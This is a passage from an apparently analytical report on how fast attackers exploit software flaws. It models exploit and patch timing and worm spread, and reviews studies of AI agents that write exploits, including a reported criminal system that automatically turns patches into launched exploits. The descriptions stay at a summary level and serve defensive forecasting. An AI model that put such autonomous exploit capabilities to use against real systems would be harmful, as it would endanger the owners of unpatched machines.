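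Rapid7 found that 71% of vulnerability exploitation from July to September 2026 started within a week of disclosure, and that the average time from disclosure to exploitation was three days (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The share was 56% in 2022, but Rapid7 chose the two samples differently, and the new one contains only 43 flaws, all of high or critical severity. With samples this small, the 15-point difference could easily be chance even if the selection rules had been the same. The larger change, from 30% to 56%, happened between 2020 and 2022.

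CrowdSec's larger sample covers 332 exploited flaws from late 2024 to mid-2026. Attackers went after 36% within a day of publication, 27% after two to seven days, and 22% after eight to 30 days. The other 15% went more than a month without an attack. Slow cases like these can raise the mean far above the median. In Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's catalog of exploited flaws was 5.0 days for 2025, but the mean was 28.5. A forecast that used only the mean would not show how many attacks come in the first week.

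### Agents that write exploits

Tests of AI agents measure the ability to write exploits more directly than attack statistics do. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 published flaws. It exploited 87% of them when given the public description and 7% without it, so finding a flaw was much harder for that model than exploiting a known one.

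Later tests covered more flaws and also measured cost. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), Ullah and colleagues had a team of agents rebuild the vulnerable software and reproduce each flaw. The agents succeeded on 428 of 841 flaws (51%), at an average cost of $2.77 each. In *Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?* (2025), security researchers Weiss and Khayet reported that their system produced exploits in 10 to 15 minutes for about a dollar each.

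These results are far from enough to show that E is now 15 minutes. Errata's 2008 objection still applies, because an exploit that works in a test copy of a program may fail against a real company's machine. The tests also favored software that researchers could obtain and run, and some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. But the models are now old, and the best agent in *CyberBinGym* could exploit some flaws without a description of them.

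In August 2026, security researchers used language models to build working exploits for two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software within a day of disclosure, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). Attackers had already used the flaws as zero-days, so this case does not show how quickly attackers could have built exploits from scratch.

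An agent may need even less than a published description. Schneier quotes an open-source maintainer whose agents needed only a rough idea of the problem to find the flaw. Open-source developers often keep a flaw under embargo, with a small group preparing the fix privately before anyone announces it. Simon Willison, a programmer whom Schneier also quotes, relays the maintainer's point that such fast discovery appears incompatible with embargoes. If a hint is enough, attackers can start work before disclosure, and E can be negative even when nobody outside the embargo found the flaw independently.

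Having an exploit does not guarantee a successful attack. In May 2026 Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working zero-day exploit. The group planned to use it on a large scale against a web-based system administration tool. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' mistakes in using the exploit probably interfered with that plan.

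### What Google saw attackers do in 2026

The best evidence on whether these abilities have changed real attacks is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, which covers January 2025 to August 2026 and was published on 30 September 2026. According to Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026), the number of exploited flaws rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to about 18 a month in 2026. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

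Zero-days rose from about eight a month in 2025 to about 11 in 2026. Subtracting them from the totals leaves roughly three n-days a month in 2025 and nearly seven in 2026. Google suggests that attackers may find it easier to use AI on patches and published descriptions than to search for new zero-days. The timing is consistent with this, but the counts do not show which exploits AI wrote, and the jump to 22 zero-days in August complicates the explanation.

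A rise in n-day attacks can make Mandiant's average look better while security gets worse. The ten flaws in the earlier example have an average of −7 days. If attackers also exploit five n-days, each three days after its patch, the average rises to −3.7 days. Attackers would then appear to have slowed down, even though they had attacked 50% more flaws and exploited each new one quickly.

Google found more direct evidence of automation in November. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that Google's researchers named exploit_agent. It continuously compares widely used software before and after each patch, works out what the change reveals, writes an exploit and launches it without human involvement. The researchers found the system and data from victims on a server its operators had left exposed. The data suggest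 the operators were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not yet seen fully autonomous systems of this kind used against real targets.

Otto's account doesn't give the number of successful break-ins or the delay between patch and attack, so it provides no value for E. It does show that attackers have put the whole sequence into operation. Google considers such systems easier to detect than human attackers because they work quickly and leave many traces, but it expects attackers to keep using them because adding new exploits takes little effort.

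Rapid7's analysts are more skeptical. Pogorelec reports that AI played an operational role in only 8% of the threat reports they tracked in the third quarter of 2026, and in the documented cases people still chose the targets. Christiaan Beek, who leads the company's intelligence work, said that AI had greatly increased the discovery of flaws but that exploitation had not risen to match. His claim about exploitation is hard to reconcile with the rise of about 70% that Google reported in the monthly number of exploited flaws. The 8% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because analysts can rarely tell from an exploit whether a person or a model wrote it. But neither company has measured how much of the increase AI caused.

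### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, show how hard it can be to date a first attack. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to use the flaws |
| 21 October | PHP's developers release patches |
| 22 October | Attempts reach the millions; Sophos, a security company, retracts a report of a successful attack |
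| 23 October | Dozens of experts say that no attempt has succeeded |
| 28 October | A news report counts 24 compromised firewalls in four countries |

If the attempt on 17 October counts, the time to exploit was −4 days. *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amazon could not tell whether that attempt would have worked on real systems. If only successful attacks count, the time to exploit could be as long as seven days, which is when *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported the compromised firewalls. The same event could therefore be recorded as a zero-day or an n-day, with dates 11 days apart.

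Amazon's record also suggests that someone knew about at least part of the problem before the patch. They might have found the flaws independently, seen a leak or worked from a hint.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) puts the attempts in the millions by the next day. Successful attacks may not have been widespread by then, since experts interviewed for *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) said most of the public exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. John Hultquist of Google was more cautious, saying that limited exploitation might already have begun. The later report of compromised firewalls supports his view.

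Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and that most did not work and were probably AI-generated. Even exploits that do not work can trigger the sensors that security companies use to date first attacks. As failed AI-written exploits become more common, the measured time to exploit may fall faster than the actual time to the first successful attack.

### The share of flaws that attackers use

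These times describe only flaws that somebody attacked, so estimating the danger from an average new flaw also requires q, the share of flaws that are exploited. Forecasters have often used a value of about 6%. *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar share, 5.5%, for flaws published between 2009 and 2018. More recent sources give much lower values.

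| Source | Flaws covered | Exploited share |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues | Published 2009–2018 | 5.5% |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Whole CVE catalog | 0.9% |
| Rapid7 | High-severity flaws, 2025 | 0.8% |
| Google | Disclosed January–August 2026 | 0.23% |

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found evidence of exploitation for 3,758 flaws, or about one in 111 of the 418,263 records in their copy of the catalog. Google's figure is one flaw in 431.

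The estimates differ by a factor of 24, mostly because the sources count different things. Jacobs and colleagues relied largely on automated detection systems, which raise an alert whenever traffic matches a known attack, whether or not the attack succeeds. Google counted flaws that its own analysts had seen attackers use. Attackers had also had years to exploit the older flaws, while some of Google's had been public for only days. The choice of q matters a great deal in a forecast. Out of 10,000 new flaws, attackers would use 23 if q is 0.23% and 600 if q is 6%.

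There is no clear sign that AI is raising q, the share of published flaws that are exploited. About 48,000 flaws entered the CVE catalog in 2025, so Google's count of 127 exploited flaws gives a q of about 0.26%. That is slightly higher than the 2026 figure, though the 2026 flaws have had less time to attract attacks. The number of exploited flaws rose quickly, but the number of published flaws rose faster, partly because AI is finding more of them. Many of the extra flaws may be in software that attackers have little interest in. The danger can therefore grow while q falls, so a forecast should track the number of exploited flaws as well as the share.

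The increase is much clearer among serious flaws. Google rates a flaw's risk by how much damage exploiting it would do and how easily attackers could exploit it. Markovic reports that in 2025 attackers exploited 28 of the flaws Google rated high risk, and in the first eight months of 2026 they exploited 75, four times the monthly rate. Rapid7 found a similar rise earlier, from 71 exploited high-severity flaws in 2024 to 146 in 2025.

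Rapid7's longer series is less convincing. It starts with only seven exploited flaws in 2022, yet the company's report on that year implies that attackers exploited about 28 notable flaws within a week of disclosure. Some of the later growth must come from changes in what Rapid7 counted.

The flaws that AI finds may also be more attractive to attackers. Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run commands on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google attributes much of the difference to researchers aiming their AI agents at critical software. The BeyondTrust flaw that six groups used within a week was one of the flaws probably found by AI, but Google calls such cases an early indicator rather than an established trend.

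Whether q rises further depends on what has kept attackers from using the other flaws. If the main obstacle was the cost of writing exploits, cheap AI-written ones should raise q. But AI agents could already reproduce half of a large sample of published flaws for under three dollars each in 2025, and a year later Google still saw attackers using only one in 431 new flaws. Attackers also need enough vulnerable machines, a way to reach them and something to gain from breaking in, which faster exploits don't provide.

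## The race between exploit and patch as a calculation

The simplest way to combine P, E and q is to treat each flaw on each machine as a race between two random delays, the time until the owner installs the patch and the time until a working exploit exists. Mean exposure is the average number of days by which the exploit comes first, counting zero when the patch comes first.

### Two exponential delays

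Assume that both delays are exponential, so an exploit has the same chance, 1/E, of appearing on any given day, just as an unpatched machine has a chance of 1/P of getting its patch. Assume also that the delays are independent. The chance that the exploit arrives first is then its share of the two daily chances:

chance of any exposure = (1/E) / (1/E + 1/P) = P / (P + E)

A machine that is still unpatched when the exploit appears will wait another P days on average, however long it has waited already. Multiplying the chance of exposure by that wait gives

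mean exposure = P² / (P + E)

The expected exposure of one machine to one flaw that attackers exploit is P² / (P + E). Averaged over all published flaws, it is q × P² / (P + E).

The same assumptions give the exploitable fraction, the share of machines that are unpatched on day t multiplied by the probability that an exploit exists by then:

exploitable fraction = exp(−t/P) × (1 − exp(−t/E))

The curve starts at zero, peaks on day E × ln(1 + P/E) and then declines. The area under it equals the mean exposure. The table compares exploits that take a month with exploits that take a day.

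| Mean patch time P | Exposure, E = 30 | Exposure, E = 1 | Increase | Peak exploitable fraction, E = 30 | Peak, E = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.3 days | 6.1 days | 4.6 times | 8% | 65% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 29 days | 1.9 times | 25% | 86% |
| 144 days | 119 days | 143 days | 1.2 times | 57% | 96% |

Faster exploits raise slow patchers' exposure by only 20%, because slow patchers were already exposed most of the time. Fast patchers' exposure rises the most in relative terms, but they remain far safer than everyone else. Exposure can never exceed P, so it can increase by at most a factor of 1 + E/P.

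We can also use the formula to calculate how much faster an owner has to patch to offset faster exploits. When E falls from 30 days to 1, an owner with a P of 144 days can restore the old exposure by cutting P to 120 days, but an owner with a P of 7 days has to cut it to 2. For a company that already patches weekly, that could mean giving up most of its testing.

### Which input matters most

Sensitivity is the percentage by which exposure changes when one input changes by 1%. Differentiating the formula gives these values:

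- exploit time: E / (P + E), with exposure rising as E falls
- patch time: (P + 2E) / (P + E)
- exploited share: 1

With E at 30 days and P at 7, the sensitivity is 0.81 for exploit time and 1.81 for patch time. With P at 144, the values are 0.17 and 1.17. The sensitivity for patch time is always larger by one, so a 1% cut in patch time always outweighs a 1% cut in exploit time. But the two are not equally easy to cut. AI may have reduced the time to write some exploits by more than 95%, and no one has reduced the time to patch a company's servers by anything close to that.

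Exposure also becomes less sensitive to E as E falls. With P at 7 days, an E of one day gives 6.1 days of exposure, an E of three hours gives 6.9, and instant exploits give 7.0. *Certifying Ghosts* warns that the median time to exploit of zero is partly an effect of rounding to whole days, and that the precise sub-day figures are unreliable, but a forecast barely depends on those figures.

Exposure is proportional to q, so using a q of 6% instead of 0.23% makes it 26 times larger. For a machine with a P of 30 days or more, no change in E could have that large an effect unless exploits had previously taken years. But q is only useful together with the number of published flaws, and both changed under Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large US organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*,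 compared 13 of these organizations with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic bars from its models. The organizations with access more than doubled their disclosures, while the share of their flaws exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds from 1.4%.

Mosk found a similar fall in the exploited share over three months when comparing with large companies outside China, but no change in the number of exploited flaws. A forecaster who lowered q but kept the old number of flaws would wrongly conclude that exposure had fallen by two-thirds. The estimates are also limited because Anthropic chose the participants and Chinese companies follow different disclosure rules.

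If AI speeds up exploitation and patching equally, halving both P and E, the exposure to each flaw also halves, but the chance that the exploit comes first, P / (P + E), stays the same. If AI also doubles the number of flaws found each month, total exposure is unchanged and twice as many flaws have an exploit before the patch is installed. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) reports the corresponding result from a more elaborate model. Speeding up discovery, exploitation and patching by a factor of four left the number of open flaws about the same but raised successful exploits from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time.

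### What a single average hides

P²/(P + E) curves upward in both P and E, so applying it to average values underestimates average exposure whenever machines or flaws differ. For example, a company might have nine laptops for every server, with a P of 7 days for laptops and 144 days for servers. If E is 30 days, the average machine is exposed for 13.1 days, and servers account for about nine-tenths of that. Applying the formula to the company's average P of 20.7 days gives only 8.5 days.

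Using the single average also exaggerates the effect of AI. If E falls to one day, exposure calculated from the average grows by a factor of 2.3, but total exposure across the laptops and servers grows by a factor of only 1.5. Most of the company's exposure was already on the servers, where faster exploits add little.

Exploit times vary even more. Householder and colleagues, in a study that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarize, found public exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 flaws. The median time until its publication was 2 days and the mean was 91. An exponential curve with a mean of 91 would have a median of 63. A mixture in which 60% of exploits take 1.1 days on average and the rest take 226 roughly reproduces both figures. For machines with a P of 30 days, the formula gives 7.4 days of exposure if E is 91, but 19 days if it is applied to the two groups separately. Forecasters who have only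 an average exploit time will therefore probably underestimate exposure, perhaps by more than half.

### Patching on a fixed cycle

Many organizations have a deadline instead of a steady daily chance of patching. Suppose they install a patch evenly over a cycle of C days, and the exploit appears on day E. Machines patched before day E have no exposure. The rest, a share of (C − E)/C, are exposed for (C − E)/2 days on average, so

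mean exposure = (C − E)² / (2C), when E is less than C

With a 30-day patch cycle, exposure is zero if the exploit takes 30 days, 4.3 days if it takes 14, and 14 days if it takes one. Under this formula, protection is complete if the patch deadline comes no later than the exploit, and it falls quickly as the deadline moves past that point.

The zero-exposure result depends on every exploit taking exactly 30 days. If exploit times are exponential with a mean of 30 days, the same 30-day cycle leaves 4.0 days of exposure, because many exploits arrive before day 30. Exposure rises to 6.8 days when the mean is 14 days and to 14.0 days when it is one day. A patching deadline equal to the average exploit time therefore does not guarantee safety.

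Microsoft changed its advice on patching deadlines in April 2026. Organizations often had 14 or 28 days to patch their devices, according to *Protect your estate* (AriaUpdated, 2026), a post on the company's blog for IT staff. Microsoft now advises them to install security updates within three days, and it classes devices still unpatched after seven days as critical. The table applies the fixed-cycle formula to these deadlines.

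| Deadline | Exposure, exploit on day 14 | Exploit on day 5 | Exploit on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 3.5 days | 9.4 days | 13.0 days |
| 14 days | 0 | 2.9 days | 6.0 days |
| 7 days | 0 | 0.3 days | 2.6 days |
| 3 days | 0 | 0 | 0.7 days |

Few companies seem to be near three days. Windows Forum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the company devices Microsoft sampled had installed an update two weeks after its release. That implies a cycle longer than 28 days if owners patch evenly, or a P above 20 days if the unpatched share falls exponentially.

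Large monthly releases increase exposure even if each exploit takes just as long to write. Microsoft's September 2026 release for Windows fixed roughly 972 flaws (Schneier, 2026, *Microsoft's Patching*). A machine that has not installed the release is exposed as soon as an exploit exists for any of them. If attackers exploit n flaws from one release, each with an exponential exploit time, the first exploit arrives after E/n days on average. With E at 30 days and three exploited flaws, the first arrives after 10 days on average. For machines with a P of 7 days, exposure to at least one exploit rises from 1.3 days to 2.9.

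### Adding zero-days

A zero-day reverses the order of events, so every machine is exposed when the patch comes out. If attackers had the exploit L days before the patch, then

mean exposure = L + P

E no longer appears. The lead time L has two parts, the time before anyone notices the attacks and the time from then until the patch. Bilge and Dumitraş's average of 312 days is for the first part and is based on only 18 cases.

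The second part is usually much shorter. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) reports a median of 9 days and a mean of 34.2. It also reports that 47.7% of the flaws had patches within a week, which fits the median, but the count printed beside that share, 63 of 344, is only 18%. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 59 flaws where the dated evidence of a patch came after the dated evidence of exploitation, by a median of 7.6 days. Most of those gaps run from a catalog listing to a Linux distributor's fix, so both dates are probably late. In the five cases that began with a direct observation of an attack, the median gap was 22.7 days.

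If a share z of exploited flaws are zero-days, the average over all exploited flaws is

mean exposure = z × (L + P) + (1 − z) × P² / (P + E)

If z is 70%, which is close to recent counts, L is 34 days and P is 30 days, cutting E from 30 days to 1 nearly doubles the exposure from n-days but raises the overall average only from 49 to 54 days. Faster exploit writing can change only the n-day term. Finding flaws before attackers do can reduce z. Mosk found that most of the fall in exploitation at the Glasswing organizations was in zero-days, with the probability of zero-day exploitation falling by about 70% relative to Chinese companies and 60% relative to large companies elsewhere.

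These averages weight every exposed day equally, but attacks on a flaw usually multiply after disclosure, so a later day of exposure is more dangerous to an ordinary machine.

Some flaws with a public fix are effectively zero-days because the fix takes so long to reach the device. The median delay on Google's Pixel phones was 181 days, so attackers who need 30 days to build an exploit from the public fix have it 151 days before the phone is patched, and attackers who need one day have it 180 days before. *Aftershock* also tested the more cautious assumption that attackers start only when the flaw is disclosed. This cut the number of exposed combinations of flaw and kernel version from 397 to 188, but most of the delay still came from how slowly fixes moved from the shared Android kernel to the phones.

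### Lohn and Jackson's model, step by step

Lohn and Jackson's 2022 model keeps the exponential curve for installation but fits more realistic curves to the other delays. It covers flaws that became public before a patch existed, about 22% of the total, so day 0 is the day of disclosure.

**Writing the patch.** Lohn and Jackson use a Weibull distribution, a relative of the exponential with a second parameter that lets the daily chance change over time. They fitted it to an earlier study of patch development:

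share of flaws with a patch by day t = 1 − exp(−(t/18.2)^0.57)

An exponent of 1 would give an exponential distribution. With an exponent of 0.57, developers are most likely to write a patch soon after disclosure, and the chance falls the longer the flaw goes unpatched. The median delay is about 10 days and the mean about 29.

**Installing the patch.** Installation follows the exponential curve with a P of 144 days. Owners can install a patch only after somebody has written it, so the model adds the two delays, for an average of about 173 days from disclosure to installation. It does this with a convolution, which averages the installation curve over every day on which the patch might have come out. The paper's printed formula appears to combine the two cumulative curves, which would produce shares above 100%, but the paper's results match the correct method. On day 55, 78% of machines are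 unpatched.

**Writing the exploit.** The third curve is a power law that an exponential term holds down:

share of flaws with an exploit by day t = 0.135 × t^0.349 × exp(−0.00079 t)

The share of flaws that already have exploits comes from ExploitDB, a public archive of exploits. It is 13% after one day, 43% after 30 days and 51% after 50. It reaches 80% around day 442 and then falls, which is impossible for a cumulative share. The error has little effect because few machines are still unpatched by then.

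Lohn and Jackson checked the curve against the private exploit developers in the RAND study and found close agreement. They did not know how many flaws those developers had left without exploits, so they picked the number that fit best, about 80. The agreement therefore supports the timing of the curve but is weak evidence for its height.

The exploitable fraction is the unpatched share multiplied by the share with an exploit. It peaks on day 55 at 0.78 × 0.52, or 41%. After a year, 8.5% of machines are still exploitable.

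In the simplest model's notation, the exploit curve is equivalent to a q of about 0.8 and an E of about 60 days. With P at 144 days and a patch ready on day 0, q × P² / (P + E) gives 81 days of exposure. Adding up Lohn and Jackson's own curves gives 85 days. The extra detail in their curves changes total exposure little and is mainly useful for showing when the exposure occurs.

### Faster exploits, faster patches, faster installation

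Lohn and Jackson then changed one delay at a time. Their published parameters imply the shares in this table.

| Scenario | Peak exploitable fraction | Exploitable on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41%, on day 55 | 37% |
| Instant patch writing | 36%, around day 45 | 31% |
| Installation five times faster | 28%, around day 19 | 10% |
| Instant exploits | 100%, on day 0 | 60% |
| Instant exploits and instant patch writing | 100%, on day 0 | 50% |
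| Instant exploits, installation five times faster | 100%, on day 0 | 15% |

Writing patches instantly helps only a little, because installation causes most of the delay. If AI made both patch writing and exploit writing instant, about a third more machines would be exploitable on day 100 than in the baseline. Faster installation leaves fewer machines exploitable on day 100 than in the baseline, even against instant exploits, but it cannot prevent the early peak.

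The policy brief that accompanies the model misstates the benefit of faster installation. It says that a fivefold speedup would reduce the number of exposed computers on day 100 by 400 percent, and CSET's one-page summary, *Cyber Swords or Shields?*, repeats the figure. A reduction can't exceed 100%, since that would leave no computers exposed. In the model, the speedup lowers the share of computers exposed on that day from 37% to 10%, which is about a fourfold difference, or a decrease of about 75%.

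The mistake also distorts the brief's comparison of patch writing with installation. Lohn and Jackson write that instant patch writing, with its reduction of about 20%, would do twenty times less than faster installation. On the same scale, instant patch writing gives a reduction of about 17% and faster installation about 75%, so the ratio is a little over four. The brief also puts the reduction in the peak at 25%, while the published parameters give about 30%. Its advice to work on installation before patch writing still holds after these corrections.

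In the instant-exploit scenario, every flaw has an exploit on day 0, whereas in the baseline a fifth of flaws never get one. If exploits were instant but still existed for only 80% of flaws, 48% of machines would be exploitable on day 100. Speed therefore accounts for a little under half of the rise from 37% to 60%, and wider coverage accounts for the rest.

AI agents do not yet have that coverage. In *ExploitGym* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 exploit-writing tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120 within a two-hour limit, but only with standard defenses switched off. Turning the defenses on cut the success rates substantially. All three agents that Wijayadi and colleagues tested also located far more flaws than they could exploit. These results suggest that forecasts should separate flaws with an E of hours from flaws that agents cannot yet exploit, instead of using one average E that shrinks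 for every flaw.

### Testing the assumptions

Lohn and Jackson treat the delays as independent and say that this may be wrong. The direction of the error depends on how attackers and owners react to each other. Suppose half of the flaws have an E of 1 day and half have 59, and half have a P of 7 days and half have 81. If the delays are independent, the mean exposure is 27 days. If owners are quickest to patch the flaws that attackers are quickest to exploit, it falls to 14 days. If attackers are quickest against the products that owners patch slowest, it rises to 40 days.

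There is evidence for both patterns. Owners patch faster after an attack they notice, which lowers exposure. Attackers also favor network equipment, which owners are slow to update, and this raises exposure. Forecasting for one type of product avoids part of the problem, because the forecast then has to assume independence only within that type.

Restricting the calculation to flaws that became public before their patch matters less. Owners can start installing patches for the other 78% on day 0. Combining the two groups in those proportions lowers the peak from 41% to about 37% and the share on day 100 from 37% to 32%.

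A more serious problem is the height of the exploit curve, which approaches 80% because its data came from places where exploits were common. Householder and colleagues found public exploits for only 4% of a much larger set of flaws. If those exploits arrived on the same schedule, the peak for the average flaw would be about 2%. The 41% peak applies to a flaw that is likely to get an exploit, so multiplying it by the total number of published flaws would greatly exaggerate the danger.

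The exponential installation curve also fails in the tail, where owners leave more machines unpatched than it predicts. Yun and colleagues found a similar tail one stage earlier, in the time developers took to fix 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects. For fix times in the first 65 weeks, the exponential scored 1.34 on a standard measure of mismatch with the data, where lower is better, and a curve that allows for very long delays scored 0.42. With a long tail, P depends heavily on a few extreme cases, so a forecaster who estimates it from a short study will usually underestimate it.

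### What 2026 data would change

The time to write patches has changed less than any other input. Lbath, Suri and colleagues reviewed a decade of public records in a 2026 *SoK* paper, separate from the 2025 *SoK* on automated repair. They found that disclosures more than doubled in 2026, while the time from report to fix did not change noticeably. Mosk likewise found that the Glasswing organizations fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, even with far more of them to fix. The Weibull curve for patch-writing time can probably stay unchanged, and errors in it would matter little.

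The calculation needs a newer curve for patch installation. The P of 144 days came from desktop programs between 2008 and 2012, and companies now patch their computers considerably faster. Faster patching makes the result more sensitive to AI. With Lohn and Jackson's E of 60 days, instant exploits would raise exposure by 42% for a machine with a P of 144 days and triple it for a machine patched five times faster.

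The exploit curve needs the largest correction, but AI agents may not be the main reason. Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack in 2026, so most of the speedup since Lohn and Jackson's data probably came earlier. In CrowdSec's sample, attackers had targeted 63% of exploited flaws within a week of publication and 85% within a month. Multiplying those shares by the shares of cases still open in Qualys' latest data gives a rough update of the model.

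| Time | Exploitable fraction, Lohn and Jackson | With recent data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 26% | 43% |
| 4 weeks | 38% | 30% |
| 1 year | 8.5% | 9% |

The updated column peaks close to Lohn and Jackson's 41%, but within about a week instead of after eight. Owners and attackers have both become faster, and the danger has moved toward the first days after disclosure. The updated week-one figure is probably too low, because Qualys counts from CISA's listing, and more machines would still have been unpatched a week after publication. Both recent sources cover only flaws that attackers used, while Lohn and Jackson's column includes the fifth of flaws that never get an exploit. Removing that fifth would raise their week-one figure to 33%, still well below the updated 43%.

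## How a worm spreads while machines are being patched

Each machine a worm infects starts attacking others, so one owner's delay in patching puts other owners at risk. Modeling the race between exploit and patch separately for each machine leaves out this effect. The damage depends on how many machines are unpatched at the same time and how fast the worm finds them. Epidemiologists already had equations for this kind of spread, and computer scientists applied them to the worms of the early 2000s with few changes.

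### From probes to a growth rate

The worms in the best-studied outbreaks picked internet addresses at random and tried each one. Most of these attempts, called probes, reached an address with no computer behind it or a computer without the flaw. The chance that a probe found a vulnerable machine was the number of vulnerable machines, N, divided by the number of addresses, which was about 4.3 billion. Multiplying that chance by the number of probes an infected machine sends gives the growth rate:

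K = probes per unit of time × N / number of addresses

At the start of an outbreak, each infected machine causes K new infections per unit of time. Once the worm has infected a share a of the vulnerable machines, the same share of its successful probes lands on machines that already have it. Each infected machine then causes only K × (1 − a) new infections, so

da/dt = K a (1 − a)

The solution is the logistic curve, where T is the time at which the worm has infected half of the machines:

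a(t) = exp(K(t − T)) / (1 + exp(K(t − T)))

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted this curve to the Code Red worm of 2001 and got a K of 1.8 per hour. With that value and 359,000 vulnerable machines, a worm starting from one machine needs 4.6 hours to infect the first 1%. In this phase the number of infections doubles every ln 2 / K, or 23 minutes. The worm then needs 2.6 hours to go from 1% to half, where new infections peak at N × K / 4 per hour. After that, it increasingly probes machines it has already infected, and it takes another 2.6 hours to reach 99%. Defenders would have the most time to act in the first phase, when only a few thousand machines worldwide show signs of infection.

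The worm's speed depends on the number of vulnerable machines, N, through K, although N does not appear separately in the logistic equation. Patching half of the machines before an outbreak halves both the number that the worm can infect and its initial growth rate.

The equation assumes that all infected machines probe at the same speed and can reach every vulnerable machine equally easily. It also assumes that nobody patches, cleans or switches off a machine during the outbreak.

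### Code Red, July and August 2001

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software. A security company published the flaw on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released the patch on 26 June. The first version of the worm appeared in the second week of July, but a programming mistake made every copy try the same addresses, so it infected few machines. A corrected version began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July, 23 days after the patch, and stopped at midnight, as programmed.

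In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy measured the outbreak by watching a large block of unused addresses. Such addresses receive little ordinary traffic, so most probes that arrived came from infected machines. They counted more than 359,000 infected addresses in less than 14 hours, with a peak of over 2,000 new ones a minute.

The logistic curve reproduces these figures well. Staniford and colleagues fitted it to hourly probe counts from a different site and put the halfway point at about 16:54 UTC. A worm with their fitted K that started from one machine at 10:00 would have infected half of 359,000 machines by about 17:06, with a peak of about 2,700 new infections a minute. The observed peak was lower, but one of the monitors lost data at about that time.

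The probe formula is less accurate: infected machines sent about 11 probes per second, which gives a K of 3.3 per hour, nearly twice the fitted value. This is probably partly because the count of 359,000 machines built up over a whole day and includes some that were switched off or unreachable for part of it. A forecaster can therefore estimate K more reliably from an outbreak's early growth than from the probe rate and machine count.

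Staniford made such a forecast during an outbreak. He had posted the first version of the model in *Code-Red* (Staniford, 2001) less than eight hours after the worm stopped, describing it as "late night, hasty math". Computers with wrong clocks kept the worm alive, and it began to spread widely again on 1 August. That evening, he reported in *CRv2 August 1st dynamics* (Staniford, 2001) that he had estimated a K of about 0.7 per hour before the growth slowed, and had used it to predict roughly when the outbreak would level off and how large it would be compared with July's.

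The drop in K from 1.8 to 0.7 implies that the number of vulnerable machines fell by more than 60%. Two other measurements suggest that owners had patched a smaller share. From 24 July, Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 of the originally infected machines every day, and only 32% had the patch before the second outbreak. On 1 August, they counted about 275,000 infected addresses, 77% of the July total. Some internet providers also blocked the worm's traffic, which lowers K without patching any machines. Because K reflects the combined effect of all defenses, using it to estimate the unpatched share can make patching look faster than it was.

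### Slammer, January 2003

Slammer, also called Sapphire, attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003, about six months after Microsoft released a patch. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that each infected machine sent an average of 4,000 probes per second early in the outbreak.

| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Time from patch to worm | 23 days | About six months |
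| Probes per second per machine | 11 | 4,000 |
| Published K | 1.8 per hour | 7 per minute |
| Doubling time from that K | 23 minutes | 5.9 seconds |
| Published doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Infected addresses counted | 359,000 in 14 hours | 74,856 in 30 minutes |

The published doubling time for Slammer, 8.5 seconds, does not match its published K of 7 infections per minute. At that K, 8.5 seconds is 1/K, the time an infected machine takes to cause one new infection, and the outbreak grows by a factor of 2.7 in that time, not 2. If the worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, K was 4.9 per minute. The probe formula gives 4.2 per minute with 75,000 machines, so the lower K may be more accurate. The 37-minute doubling time given for Code Red also looks like 1/K, for a K of 1.6 per hour. The difference hardly matters for defenders, who could not have reacted within minutes.

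Slammer followed the logistic curve only at first. With a growth rate K between 4.9 and 7 per minute, the curve reaches 90% of the machines in two to three minutes, but the worm took about ten because its probes filled the network connections its copies needed to spread. At the peak, the infected machines together sent about 55 million probes per second, less than a fifth of what 75,000 machines would have sent at the early rate per machine.

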